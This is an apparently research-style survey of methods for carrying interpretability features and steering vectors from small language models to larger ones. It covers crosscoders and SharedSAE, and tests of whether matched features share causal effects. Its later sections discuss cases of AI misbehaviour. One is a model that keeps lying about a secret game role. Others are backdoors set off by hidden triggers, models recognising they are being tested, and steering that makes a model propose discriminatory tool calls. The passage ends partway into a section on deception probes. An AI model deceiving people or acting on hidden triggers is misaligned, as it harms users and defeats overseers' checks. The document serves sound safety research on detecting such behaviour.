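A crosscoder is an SAE that researchers train on two or more models at once. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all of them use the same list of features. For each token, the crosscoder averages the models' scores for every feature, keeps the highest averages, and rebuilds every model's activation vector from the result. Feature i therefore has one activation but a separate decoder vector for each model. The relative length of these vectors,

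‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

is close to 0.5 for a feature that both models share, and close to 1 or 0 for a feature that belongs to one of them.

Crosscoders tend to find shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations lowers the loss more than a feature that helps with only one model's. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* introduces a version that reserves part of the dictionary for each model. On artificial data with known features, this version found more of the features unique to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it also mislabelled more shared features as unique.

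The same work uses a crosscoder to move a steering vector for sycophancy from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to Qwen3-8B. The method finds the shared features whose Llama decoder vectors are most similar to the steering vector, then averages those features' Qwen decoder vectors, weighted by that similarity. In the examples shown, the new vector made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. The two models have different tokenizers, a complication the stitching studies avoided, but they are about the same size.

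A crosscoder averages scores from all its models, so an auditor who wanted to monitor the larger model would normally have to run the smaller one too.

### How SharedSAE works

SharedSAE, by Ognev and colleagues, removes this drawback. They trained it on four base models from different families (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B), using 4 million aligned text positions. It has 32,768 features, 128 of which are active at each position.

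First, each model's encoder turns its activation vector xₘ into a list with one score per feature:

aₘ = ReLU(Eₘ(xₘ − bₘ) + cₘ)

Here bₘ and cₘ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. The lists have the same length for all four models, even though their activation vectors don't.

Next, SharedSAE selects one set of features, I, for all the models. It divides each list by its length, adds up the results (the "votes"), and keeps the highest totals:

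I = TopK(Σₘ aₘ / ‖aₘ‖)

The division matters because the models' activation vectors differ in typical length by a factor of up to about a thousand. Each model accounts for about a quarter of the total vote with the division, whereas Gemma accounted for 93% in a version without it.

Each model's decoder then rebuilds its activation vector from the selected features, using that model's own scores:

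x̂ₘ = Dₘ(aₘ, with all features outside I set to zero) + bₘ

During training, SharedSAE also rebuilds each model's activations from every other model's scores, after rescaling them to the right overall size. The loss adds these cross-reconstruction errors to the ordinary ones. This pushes feature i to stand for the same thing in every model.

Finally, in a random half of the training steps, a single model's scores determine the selection for all four. Ognev and colleagues call this vote dropout, and it prepares SharedSAE for use with one model at a time. When Gemma ran alone, the reconstruction explained 73% of the variance with vote dropout, compared with 16% in an early version without it.

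### What the shared dictionary achieves

Ognev and colleagues compared SharedSAE, run on one model at a time, with SAEs they trained separately for each model and then matched by best correlation.

| Average or median over the four models | SharedSAE | Separate SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 80.3% | 83.1% |
| Correlation between a feature's activations in two models | 0.785 | 0.428 |
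| Shared tokens among the 50 where a feature fires most strongly | 31.5 | 13.5 |

SharedSAE keeps 96.6% of the separate SAEs' explained variance, and its features correlate 1.8 times as strongly across models as theirs do. The shared features agree across four model families about as well as matched features agree between two separate SAEs of the same Qwen3 model trained from different seeds, which had a median correlation of 0.77.

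The labels transfer well, at least for features that have a clear one. In a sample of 100 features, only about 17% of the labels scored at least 0.9 for clarity in one or more models. (Labels for the separate SAEs did no better.) The labels that reached 0.9 averaged 0.85 for clarity across all four models. Features with good labels in one model also tended to have good ones in the others, with correlations of about 0.92 for how specific the labels were and how well they fitted the activations.

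In another test, Ognev and colleagues labelled 90 features for each of the four models without looking at the other models' labels. All four labels described the same concept for 88 of the features. However, they had picked these features from a pool chosen partly for high correlation between models, so the rate of agreement for ordinary features is probably lower.

What the features do is less consistent across models. Ognev and colleagues gave each feature an input score for how well it detects patterns in the text and an output score for how much it affects what the model writes. The mean correlation between features' scores in one model and their scores in another was 0.52 for input and 0.48 for output. For a related measure, whether steering a feature produces the behaviour in its label, the correlation was only 0.37 to 0.46.

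They also tested causal effects more directly by adding a feature's decoder vector and recording the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap was 19% for the same feature in two models and zero for mismatched features. This somewhat understates the agreement, because words with the same meaning in different languages don't count as overlap. For example, a geology feature promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and Chinese words for the same ideas in Qwen3.

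Steering with 12 labelled features gave similar results. When the features were set to the strength of a strong natural activation, the share of responses containing the labelled concept rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. Random features barely changed that share. Features for broad topics usually worked in three or four of the models. Features for month names and other specific tokens detected those tokens reliably but didn't steer any model. An auditor could therefore carry over a feature that is accurate as a detector but useless for steering.

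### Does joint training build in the agreement?

The features may agree only because the training forced them to. The loss rewards cross-reconstruction, and when all models share one selection, their features fire together by design. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge this and report several controls.

The most basic check is to let each model select its features alone, as in the table above. The median correlation falls from 0.90 under joint selection to 0.785, so joint selection explains only a small part of the correlation. The models' separate selections share an average of 59 of the 128 features, compared with about 3 after a shuffle. On Wikipedia text, which SharedSAE wasn't trained on, the median correlation is still 0.72.

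These results show that the agreement is real and extends to new text, but the encoders were trained to agree. That training contributes to the agreement, though much of it remains without it. In an earlier version, dropping the cross-reconstruction errors from the loss lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70.

As a control, Ognev and colleagues used artificial data to test whether forcing models to share features does any harm. They built three artificial models from 512 known concepts and trained a shared dictionary on them. This dictionary recovered as many concepts as separate SAEs with free matching. The result is reassuring, but the artificial models did share their concepts, and it is uncertain whether real models do.

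I think a narrower form of the objection still holds. Each row of an encoder works much like a probe, and training can adjust it to fire whenever the corresponding feature fires in the other models. If training succeeds, the information must be present in the model's activations. That doesn't show that the model uses the information, and the weaker causal results suggest that it often uses it differently than the other models do.

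### Attaching a new model

A shared dictionary would save little work if researchers had to retrain it for every new model, so Ognev and colleagues freeze the original encoders and decoders. This keeps the meaning of each feature number fixed. They run the new model on the same text and train only its own encoder, decoder and offsets. The original models' joint vote selects the features in half of the training steps, and the new model selects them alone in the other half.

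This worked for each of the four original models when that model was left out of the first stage and added later. It also worked for Qwen3.5-2B, which has a different architecture, Hunyuan-1.8B, which comes from another company, and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. When run alone, the added models reached 97% to 101% of the explained variance of their own separate SAEs. The new features fired on the same text as the old ones about as consistently as in the original four models.

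They also tried mapping the new model's activations linearly into Qwen3's space and using Qwen3's encoder and decoder there, which is essentially the stitching approach without further training. For Gemma, this explained 69% as much variance as the separate SAE, compared with 98% for the attached encoder and decoder. But the correlation with the original models' features fell only from 0.785 to 0.722, so a linear map may be good enough for carrying over detectors even when it reconstructs the activations poorly.

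Like matching, attaching a model saves labelling and searching but little training, because the new encoder and decoder are as large as those of a separate SAE. All the models in these tests had between about 1 and 2 billion parameters, so the results don't show that the features would transfer to much larger models. A dictionary built from small models may lack a feature for a concept that only a large model represents. Low explained variance would be a sign of this, but a missing rare concept might not lower it noticeably.

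### Choosing a method

A good match between separate dictionaries is independent evidence that both models have the feature, because researchers train each dictionary without reference to the other model. These alternatives lack this advantage, since a stitch or a shared dictionary supplies a counterpart whether or not both models have the feature.

If the larger model has its own SAE, a researcher can also use the two methods to check each other. They can move a feature up through a stitch and look for a decoder vector in the larger dictionary that points the same way. Both vectors are then in the same space, so their cosine is meaningful. If the larger model's feature also fires on the same text as the original, the two results together are stronger evidence than either alone.

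| Method | What it needs | What it gives | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | a separate SAE for each model | scored pairs, with some features left unmatched | pairs up to Gemma-2-2B and 9B |
| Stitching map | activations from both models, and an SAE, probe or steering vector from the small one | moved features with their old numbers, or a head start in training a new SAE | pairs up to Gemma-2-2B and 9B, always with the same tokenizer |
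| Crosscoder | joint training, and normally all models running during use | shared features and features unique to one model | Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with an 8B DeepSeek model |
| SharedSAE | joint training on aligned text | one set of numbers and labels, usable with one model at a time | four base models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters |
| Attaching to a frozen SharedSAE | a finished SharedSAE, and a new encoder and decoder | the existing numbers and labels in a new model | models with 1 to 2 billion parameters |

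## What must a matched profile show before a finding can be carried over?

Suppose a researcher has found out something about a feature in a small model, and a feature in a larger model has a similar activation profile. To conclude that the finding holds in the larger model, the researcher may have to establish up to five things:

1. The match is better than chance, and about as good as a match between two SAEs of the same model.
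2. The two features also fire alike on new inputs, including rare, adversarial and safety-relevant ones.
3. The label fits the larger model's feature even on near-miss prompts, which lie close to the edge of what the label covers.
4. Ablating or steering the two features changes the two models' outputs in the same way.
5. The larger model's feature matters for the behaviour in question.

Which of these the researcher needs depends on what kind of finding it is.

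| Evidence | Label | Detector | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match above chance and near the ceiling | yes | yes | helps to find a candidate |
| Agreement on new inputs | yes | yes, with error rates | for ablation |
| Label fits near-miss prompts | yes | no | no |
| Same causal effect | no | no | yes |
| Matters for the behaviour | no | must predict it, need not cause it | yes |

A feature can work as a detector even if its label is wrong. If a feature labelled "legal language" reliably flags fraud, an auditor can use it to detect fraud in the larger model after setting a new cut-off and measuring its error rates there.

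### A real match, on more than one kind of text

Shuffling the texts and repeating the search gives the chance level, and matching the feature to a second SAE of the small model gives the ceiling. Suppose the best match in the larger model scores 0.60. If the feature's best match in the second SAE scores 0.62, the change of model has barely lowered the score. If it scores 0.95, the larger model's candidate is probably a different or narrower feature. A low ceiling doesn't make a weak match more useful, because a detector built on that match makes the same errors whatever their cause.

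Because the winning score is partly luck, researchers should choose the partner on one set of texts and score it on another.

The new texts should differ in kind, because a match can depend on the topic even within one model. Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs of a very small model on stories about animals and about family. They used optimal transport to measure what share of a feature's weight went to particular partner features. The share differed significantly between topics in 91 of 120 tests.

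Features that fire rarely or weakly also match less well between SAEs. Suvorikova and colleagues sorted the features of three somewhat larger models by energy (average squared activation). The low-energy features that held 10% of the total energy accounted for 28% to 40% of the mismatch between SAEs, while the high-energy features that held 50% accounted for 16% to 29%. A feature for jailbreak attempts, measured on ordinary web text, would probably be in the low-energy group.

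As with absorption, an overall score can hide a failure on rare inputs. If jailbreak attempts account for 1% of a feature's energy, a partner that misses all of them can still have a similarity of 0.995. It is better to report scores and miss rates separately for ordinary text, the behaviour of interest, and disguised or reworded versions of that behaviour.

Each group also needs enough examples. If the partner fires on all 30 jailbreak prompts in a test, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%. With 300 prompts and no misses, it could be as high as about 1%. These limits apply only to jailbreaks like those in the test. An attacker can look for inputs that the feature misses, so the test should include prompts written or optimised to avoid it.

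### Testing the label on near-miss prompts

Near-miss prompts test a feature's label in two ways. The feature should activate on prompts that contain the concept in an unusual form, but not on prompts that share the concept's typical words or setting without the concept.

Karne tested three model sizes with translated and reworded sentences, which are prompts of the first kind. The table shows how often features with content labels failed to fire on other versions of a sentence, at the latest layer tested in each model.

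| Model and layer | English rewording | Russian original | Serbian, average of two scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, layer 22 | 6% | 14% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 41 | 10% | 14% | 33% |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 53 | 7% | 15% | 30% |

The three models look almost the same in English and Russian, but the smallest does much worse in Serbian. (The 54% figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 43% to 67%.) So a label could fit equally well in the 1B and 27B models on English text but cover Serbian much better in the 27B model. Karne didn't match individual features between the models, so the table doesn't show how the range of any one feature changes with size.

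Features with content labels in the 27B model also fired on about 22% of unrelated English sentences at layer 16, and on about 5% at layer 53. Karne then checked 60 of the misses by hand. The label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was present in the missed sentence in only 58%. In the rest, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions for a reason the label didn't mention. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" had fired on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands.

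Many of the misses in the table are not failures to detect the labelled concept. Karne did the check alone and could see which script each feature had missed, so the percentages are rough. They are still a good reason to write new prompts for the larger model's feature instead of copying the small model's label.

### Firing alike and pointing alike are independent

To carry over an intervention, researchers need to know what the features do. Two features could differ in when they fire and in which direction they add to the activation vector. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that, for two SAEs at the same place in one model, similarity in firing doesn't constrain similarity in direction, or the reverse. Their two counterexamples are simple, and the SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly in both.

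For the first, suppose every activation vector is a positive multiple of one direction, g:

a = zg

Each SAE has two features, both with decoder vector g. The weak-signal feature fires when z is at most 2, and the strong-signal feature fires when z is above 2. If the weak-signal feature of one SAE is compared with the strong-signal feature of the other, the decoder similarity is 1 because the vectors are identical, but the activation similarity is 0 because the features never fire together.

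For the second, suppose every activation vector contains two perpendicular directions in equal amounts:

a = z(g₁ + g₂)

Each SAE has one feature that adds g₁ and another that adds g₂, and both always fire with strength z. If we compare the g₁ feature of one SAE with the g₂ feature of the other, the activation similarity is 1 and the decoder similarity is 0. We couldn't tell these two features apart by when they fire, however much text we used. If later layers used g₁ to choose the language of the answer and g₂ to choose its tone, ablating the two features would have different effects.

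### What determines whether ablations have the same effect

Suvorikova and colleagues also define a similarity for causal effects. Let hⱼ(x) be the activation of feature j on input x, and dⱼ its decoder vector, scaled to length 1. Let F stand for the rest of the model, which turns an activation vector a(x) into logits, the scores for every possible next token. Ablating feature j changes the logits by

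eⱼ(x) = F(a(x) − hⱼ(x)dⱼ) − F(a(x))

The causal similarity of features j and k is the uncentred cosine of these changes, where E is the average over inputs:

s(j, k) = E[eⱼ · eₖ] / √(E‖eⱼ‖² · E‖eₖ‖²)

Ablating a feature changes nothing on inputs where it doesn't fire, so only inputs on which both features fire add to the numerator. Two features that never fire together therefore have a causal similarity of 0.

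To go further, suppose that the logits respond linearly to small changes in the activation vector, and in the same way on every input. A matrix J then records how much each logit changes per unit of change in each entry of the vector, and the effect of ablation becomes

eⱼ(x) = −hⱼ(x) Jdⱼ

The vector Jdⱼ doesn't depend on the input, so it can be taken out of the averages:

E[eⱼ · eₖ] = E[hⱼhₖ] (Jdⱼ · Jdₖ)

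E‖eⱼ‖² = E[hⱼ²] ‖Jdⱼ‖²

Dividing gives

s(j, k) = activation similarity × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ)

The cosine measures how similar the two features' effects on the output are. If two features have an activation similarity of 0.9 and their output effects have a cosine of 0.3, the causal similarity is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Since a cosine is never above 1, the causal similarity can't exceed the activation similarity.

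Comparing decoder vectors doesn't show whether two features have the same effects. Two decoder vectors can have a cosine of 0.98 and opposite effects on the output if later layers ignore the large part they share and respond only to the small part in which they differ. Perpendicular decoder vectors can also have identical effects. So a researcher who moves a feature through a stitching map and finds a nearly parallel decoder vector in the larger model still has to test whether the two features have the same causal effects.

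### Extending the formula to two models

Suvorikova and colleagues prove their result only for two SAEs at one location in one model. The extension below to two models is not in their paper.

Let feature j belong to a small model S and feature k to a larger model L. Both models read the same text and have the same vocabulary. Their decoder vectors can't be compared directly, but Jₛdⱼ and Jʟdₖ both have one entry per vocabulary token, in the same order, so their cosine is well defined. The derivation multiplies only logit changes and activations, never decoder vectors from different models. It therefore goes through unchanged:

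s(j, k) = activation similarity × cos(Jₛdⱼ, Jʟdₖ)

This requires aligned tokens, small ablations, and a separate fixed J for each model. Subtracting the average change from each logit vector before comparing is also sensible, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change a model's predictions.

In this setting, two features must have matching activation profiles to have matching ablation effects, but matching profiles are not enough. The matched features of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have an average correlation of about 0.6, so their average causal similarity would be at most about 0.6. It would reach that limit only if both features in every pair pushed the output in exactly the same direction.

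Steering is different because it adds the decoder vector whether or not the feature fires. In the linear setting, the similarity of two steering effects is cos(Jₛdⱼ, Jʟdₖ), which is 0.3 in the example. A matching profile helps researchers find a candidate for steering, but doesn't limit how well the candidate can work.

The formula also doesn't measure the size of an effect. Two features can have a causal similarity of 1 even if ablating the larger model's feature changes the logits a hundred times less. Researchers should report the effect's size as well as its direction.

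### How well the linear picture holds

With a fixed J, ablating a feature always pushes the logits in the same direction, and only the strength of the push varies. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested whether this is true of features in Gemma-2-2B. They compared value-like features, which carry fixed information such as which country a city is in, with pointer-like features, which support an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying a word from earlier in the text.

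A pointer-like feature was selected for a task, such as copying or translating, if it was active on at least 90% of the prompts that the model answered correctly, and consistently so across different kinds of prompt. Ablating all the features selected for a task at once lowered accuracy in each of the 12 combinations of task and SAE type. In one case, removing nine features cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine other features with similar activation left it at 94% on average. The selected features therefore have a causal role, at least as a group.

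Hoang and colleagues then ablated features one at a time in up to 64 contexts each. Only 3 of the 239 pointer-like features, and 25 of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data, pushed the logits in one consistent direction. The exact share depends on the thresholds, because the criteria are strict and over half of these value-like features fitted none of the patterns in the study. But a fixed J still describes most of the features they tested poorly.

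A copying feature acts like a pointer, raising the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. To test whether two models have the same copying feature, researchers must compare the two features' effects prompt by prompt, because a list of the tokens each one promotes on average would not show the agreement.

If J varies between inputs, activation similarity is no longer a strict upper limit on causal similarity. Suppose two features share half of their tokens, and each affects the output only on those shared tokens. Their activation similarity is 0.5, but their causal similarity could be 1. This is another reason to measure eⱼ and eₖ directly instead of estimating them from the formula.

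### The same feature can matter more in one dictionary than in another

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), Cho, Wu and colleagues studied features that fire on a single word and its variants. These are the easiest features to compare because it is clear what each should do. They ablated each feature wherever it fired, recorded the change in the logit of its word, and compared the results with those for random features of similar strength from the same SAE.

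Ablation lowered the word's logit significantly more than in the controls in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE. With the Gemma Scope SAEs, the effect appeared in all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B and all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B. This is encouraging for carrying over findings about the simplest features, although the study didn't match individual features between the two models.

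Most individual effects are small. Among features for ordinary nouns, only 13% changed the logit by more than 0.1. A feature can fire reliably on a word and still barely affect whether the model predicts that word.

The effects of ablation also depend on the SAE. In Gemma-3-1B, ablation had a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers with Gemma Scope SAEs, compared with 18 of 25 with BatchTopK SAEs. The word stayed close to its original rank after 91% of ablations with Gemma Scope SAEs, compared with 68% with BatchTopK SAEs. Cho and colleagues measured the rank at the same layer, by reading a prediction from the activation vector there. A word that keeps its rank probably has other features supporting it.

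Cho and colleagues report even higher recovery, 96% to 98%, for SAEs from the Llama Scope suite. Those SAEs belong to different language models, so the models could explain the higher recovery. The Gemma-3-1B comparison is cleaner because it holds the model fixed, and it shows that an ablation result can change even then. So when ablation works in the small model but not in the larger one, the difference may come from the SAEs.

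A fair comparison also uses similar relative depths in both models. Ablations in late layers changed the output directly and much more strongly than ablations in early layers, which mostly disrupted the layers after them.

SharedSAE's features likewise agreed more closely across models in when they fired than in which tokens they promoted.

### Running a fair causal comparison

Researchers can run both models on the same prompts, ablate the matched features at the same tokens, and compare how the logits change. They can repeat the test with two SAEs of the small model to estimate the highest agreement to expect between the two models. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses this design to compare the effect of ablating one feature across separately trained SAEs.

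An SAE's reconstruction error changes the model's output by itself, and by different amounts in different models. Hoang and colleagues therefore use the full reconstruction as the baseline and compare it with the reconstruction minus one feature.

A control should show that the effect is specific. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) removes randomly chosen features until their combined contribution vector is about as long as that of the target features. Removing the same number of features wouldn't be enough, because some features contribute far more than others. In a toy model with known features, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures the ratio of an ablation's effect on its intended target to its effect on everything else. A ratio near 1 means the ablation does only general damage.

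A failed ablation is weaker evidence than a successful one. As *Many Are My Names* (2026) explains, other features may carry the same information, and the model may recover it from other tokens. If the larger dictionary has split the feature into several, the researcher should ablate them together.

Ablation and steering also provide different kinds of evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats ablation as evidence that a feature is necessary on the inputs tested, and steering as evidence that it is sufficient in a given context. If an intervention only removes a feature, the ablation result must hold in the larger model. If it adds the feature, the steering result must hold there. *Many Are My Names* steers in both directions because the two directions can have seemingly unrelated effects. It counts only effects that appear in both the model's most likely answer and randomly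 sampled ones.

### Does the feature matter for the behaviour?

A feature can change next-token scores without affecting the behaviour an auditor cares about, which usually extends over a whole answer. Correlation with the behaviour isn't enough either. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) selected 300 SAE features partly because their activations correlated with whether the model answered correctly. Ablating them one at a time changed the model's calibration error (the gap between its confidence and its accuracy) by an average of about 0.01 percentage points. Steering with the 50 to 300 features that looked most useful under ablation didn't improve accuracy or calibration, and often made both worse.

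The test has to measure the behaviour itself and control for other damage caused by the ablation. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studies a direction in activation space associated with capitulation, where a model gives up a correct answer. It compares only questions that the model first answered correctly both with and without that direction ablated. Otherwise, a model that had only become worse at the questions could appear to capitulate less or more. The paper also ablates a direction that had failed an earlier validation check. If this also changed the behaviour, the ablation would be disturbing the model in some general way.

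The same design works for a matched pair of features. Ablating each feature should change the behaviour by a similar amount in both models, and by more than a control ablation does.

### A feature labelled "deception"

Suppose a feature in Gemma-2-2B is labeled "deception", and the matched feature in Gemma-2-9B fires on the same passages about fraud, betrayal and lies. If the match is well above chance and holds on new text, it is good evidence that both models have a feature for the topic of deceit. It doesn't show whether either model uses that feature when it deceives someone.

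To find out whether a feature responds to the topic of lying or the act of lying, we can use prompts that separate the two. We count the model as lying if it gives a false answer to a question it answers correctly when it has no reason to lie.

| Situation | Feature for the topic of deceit | Feature used in deceiving |
|---|---|---|
| The model accurately summarises a fraud trial | fires | silent |
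| The model, acting as a shop assistant, falsely claims that a printer is in stock | silent | fires |
| The model makes the same claim when it is true | silent | silent |
| The model gives a false answer because it has the fact wrong | silent | silent |
| The model writes dialogue for a lying character | fires | uncertain |

The shop examples are the most useful because the answers can be word for word the same, neither mentions deceit, and only the facts given in the prompt differ.

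A difference in firing would still be only a correlation. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found features that were almost always active under truthful instructions and almost always inactive under deceptive ones, or the reverse. These features could be responding to the instruction to lie, which only one of the prompts contains, without helping to produce the lie.

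*The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested whether features with deception-related labels control lying. Llama 3.3 70B played a game in which it had a secret role and kept denying it. The researchers turned such features all the way down or up, including one labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", and the model kept lying in every case. They point out that the labels may be inaccurate, or that the SAE may not have captured the mechanism behind the lies. Several features may also control lying together, or the chosen features may have been inactive at the time, in which case turning them down to zero would change nothing. Separating these explanations would require recording the features' activations during the lies and ablating the active ones together.

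An auditor who only wants a detector can skip the causal tests, but should compare the matched feature with a simpler tool, a probe trained directly on the larger model. On Gemma-2-27B, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that classifiers using SAE features generally detected deception about as well as, or slightly worse than, classifiers using the full activation vectors. The matched feature would have to do at least as well as the probe, unless there are too few labelled examples of the larger model lying to train one.

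For an intervention, the evidence should come from both ablating the feature and steering with it. Ablation should make the model lie less on the shop prompts while it still answers ordinary questions correctly. Steering on honest prompts should make the model state falsehoods about facts it otherwise gets right. If steering only makes the model write about liars and fraud, the feature represents the topic of deception rather than the model's own lying.

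Suppose ablation cuts the rate of lying from 60% to 10% in the 2B model but only from 60% to 55% in the 9B model, where a control ablation reduces it just as much. The label may carry over, and so may a detector for text about deceit, but the intervention doesn't. A different problem arises if the 2B model hardly ever lies on these prompts, perhaps because it can't track what the other person believes. Ablation then has almost no lying to reduce, so the result provides no evidence about whether the feature contributes to lying in the 9B model.

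## Do safety findings from small models hold in larger ones?

Several teams have moved safety-related steering vectors from a small model to a larger one, often with clear effects on the larger model's behaviour. Most of these vectors are differences between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts, not SAE features. The evidence that detectors carry over is weaker, and some of it comes from repeating an analysis on models of several sizes without moving a detector between them. Safety-relevant SAE features are the least tested, since the SAE features that Bello and colleagues moved were for capital letters, dogs and French.

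### Refusal and backdoors

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues used a learned map, as in the stitching studies, to move steering vectors between models in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families (*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, ICML 2025).

Oozeer and colleagues tested vectors moved between models on three tasks. The first was refusing harmful prompts, and the second was removing a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger in the prompt sets off. The third, which they call corrupted capabilities, is harder because they fine-tuned models on useful knowledge tied to a backdoor, and an intervention has to remove the backdoor while leaving the knowledge intact. They report that the moved vectors changed the models' outputs in predictable ways, and conclude that small models can be used to align larger ones efficiently.

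The kind of map seems to matter. Bello and colleagues moved their refusal vector successfully with an affine map, but they say the ICML study, which mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder, got mixed or negative results with affine maps.

They also point out that Oozeer and colleagues trained the map on the same data from which they derived the steering vectors. This makes success much easier. Let s₁ and s₀ be the small model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and t₁ and t₀ the larger model's averages on the same prompts. If an affine map fits these prompts well, then

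Ws₁ + b ≈ t₁

Ws₀ + b ≈ t₀

and subtracting gives

W(s₁ − s₀) ≈ t₁ − t₀

The right-hand side is the larger model's own refusal vector, so the transferred vector would work even if the two models represented refusal in unrelated ways. Researchers could have computed it from the larger model's activations alone. A nonlinear map has even more freedom to fit the data.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tests for this problem by moving refusal directions between models of different architectures. It replaces the flexible map with one that can only rotate the activations, so the map can't build a new refusal direction in the target model. Removing the rotated direction still made harmful requests succeed more often in every non-transformer architecture tested, and a random direction sent through the same map had much less effect. This is better evidence that the models share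 something about refusal, but the test compares architectures rather than model sizes.

Bello and colleagues trained their map on general text and chats, so the objection applies less to their result. But their procedure saved little work. Before fitting the map, they searched for a pair of layers where steering worked in both models, so they had already found a working refusal vector in the larger one.

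The same study comes closest to testing evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, because one of its multiple-choice question sets is about whether humans are watching the model. However, a model's answers to such questions are weak evidence of what it does during a real test. None of these studies transferred a persona feature between models. Researchers have linked this type of feature to emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general.

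### Unsafe tool calls

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) carry out the most careful test of a safety intervention across model sizes. They study models that can call tools, such as a function that filters job applications. In one scenario, a user asks the model to exclude applicants who went to public schools or live in poor neighbourhoods. Ministral-3-14B refuses, but when steered with a direction from Ministral-3-8B, it proposes a tool call that applies the filter.

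To find the direction, Bonás and colleagues sampled four answers to each harmful request and had language models judge whether each answer contained an unsafe call. Let A(x) be the small model's activation vector at the end of prompt x, z(x) the share of unsafe answers, and z̄ the average share. The direction is

d ∝ average of (z(x) − z̄) · A(x)

so prompts that led to more unsafe calls than average pull the direction towards their activations, and the others push it away. (They compute this separately for five languages and add the results.)

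They then moved the direction with a linear map fitted only on harmless tool-use prompts, so the map had no harmful examples from which to reconstruct the larger model's own direction. They left out the map's offset because a direction is a difference between two points, and the offset cancels. Bello and colleagues included the offset, which gave all their moved vectors a common component unrelated to the behaviour.

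Bonás and colleagues tried to raise the rate of unsafe calls when the system prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests, and to lower it when the prompt gave no such instruction. Each result below is based on 800 answers. The last column is a control in which they estimated the direction in the larger model after shuffling the unsafe-call rates among groups of related scenarios.

| Goal and larger model | Unsafe calls at baseline | Moved direction | Larger model's own direction | Shuffled control |
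|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise: Qwen3.5-27B, from 9B | 0% | +76 points | +1 | 0 |
| Raise: Ministral-3-14B, from 8B | 1% | +4 | +7 | 0 |
| Raise: Llama-3.1-70B, from 8B | 4% | +28 | +77 | +47 |
| Lower: Ministral-3-14B, from 8B | 19% | −8 | −3 | +7 |
| Lower: Llama-3.1-70B, from 8B | 48% | −35 | −30 | −18 |

Random directions of the same length changed the rates by less than two points, so the moved directions have an effect that random ones don't. But random directions are too easy a comparison, because in the 70B model the shuffled direction raised unsafe calls more than the moved one did. The moved direction's increase is therefore poor evidence that the 8B model's direction carried information specific to unsafe calls.

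The reductions are more convincing, because the moved direction lowered the 70B model's rate about twice as much as the shuffled one. But a control direction for making any tool call, safe or unsafe, lowered the rate by 28 points, so some of the 35-point reduction may come from a general reluctance to use tools. Any such reluctance can't be very strong, because none of the interventions lowered accuracy by more than three points on a separate test of legitimate tool use.

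Comparing the small model's direction with the larger model's own isn't entirely fair to either, because Bonás and colleagues chose a steering strength for each separately. For the Ministral reduction, the 14B model's own direction looks worse in the table only because its chosen strength was a quarter of that used for the small model's direction. At equal strength, it lowered the rate by 11 points. The small model's direction was clearly more useful only for Qwen, possibly because the 27B model made too few unsafe calls to estimate a good direction.

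The measured size of the effects also depends on which model judges the answers. For the 70B model, the reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points across three judge models. Two of the judges disagreed on 59% of the answers that contained a candidate call, and no humans checked the labels.

Only a direction carries over in this study. Bonás and colleagues chose the layer and steering strength again for each larger model, using that model's own unsafe behaviour. An auditor using their method would still need harmful test prompts and a way to judge the larger model's answers.

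### A much larger gap in size

The larger model in each of these pairs is about two to nine times the size of the smaller one. *VERS* (2026) tests a much wider gap, from Qwen3-1.7B to models as large as Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has about 140 times as many parameters. Reasoning models often interrupt themselves to doubt what they have just written, and *VERS* transfers a direction that suppresses this behaviour, which isn't a safety problem. After an affine map, the 1.7B model's direction reduced the number of doubting paragraphs and the length of the reasoning at every size tested.

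The same study also moved a tool for reading activations from a 1.7B model to 8B and 30B models, and this worked less well. One part of the tool describes an activation vector in words, and another rebuilds the vector from the description. The rebuilt vectors explain 63% of the variance on the 1.7B model, but only 33% to 39% on the larger models, even with maps to translate between the activation spaces. The descriptions also contain little that is specific to the larger models.

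It makes sense that reading is harder to carry over than steering, because steering only requires the map to send one direction to roughly the right place, and researchers can correct its strength afterwards. For reading, the map has to preserve whatever the larger model is representing, including things the small model represents poorly or not at all. A successful steering transfer is therefore weak evidence that a monitor for the same behaviour would also transfer.

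### Deception probes at four sizes

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained linear probes on Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. There were three kinds of deception:

- false answers to factual questions, on instruction from the system prompt
- role-play in which the model's character deceives someone
- answers from a benchmark called MASK that contradict what the model appears to believe

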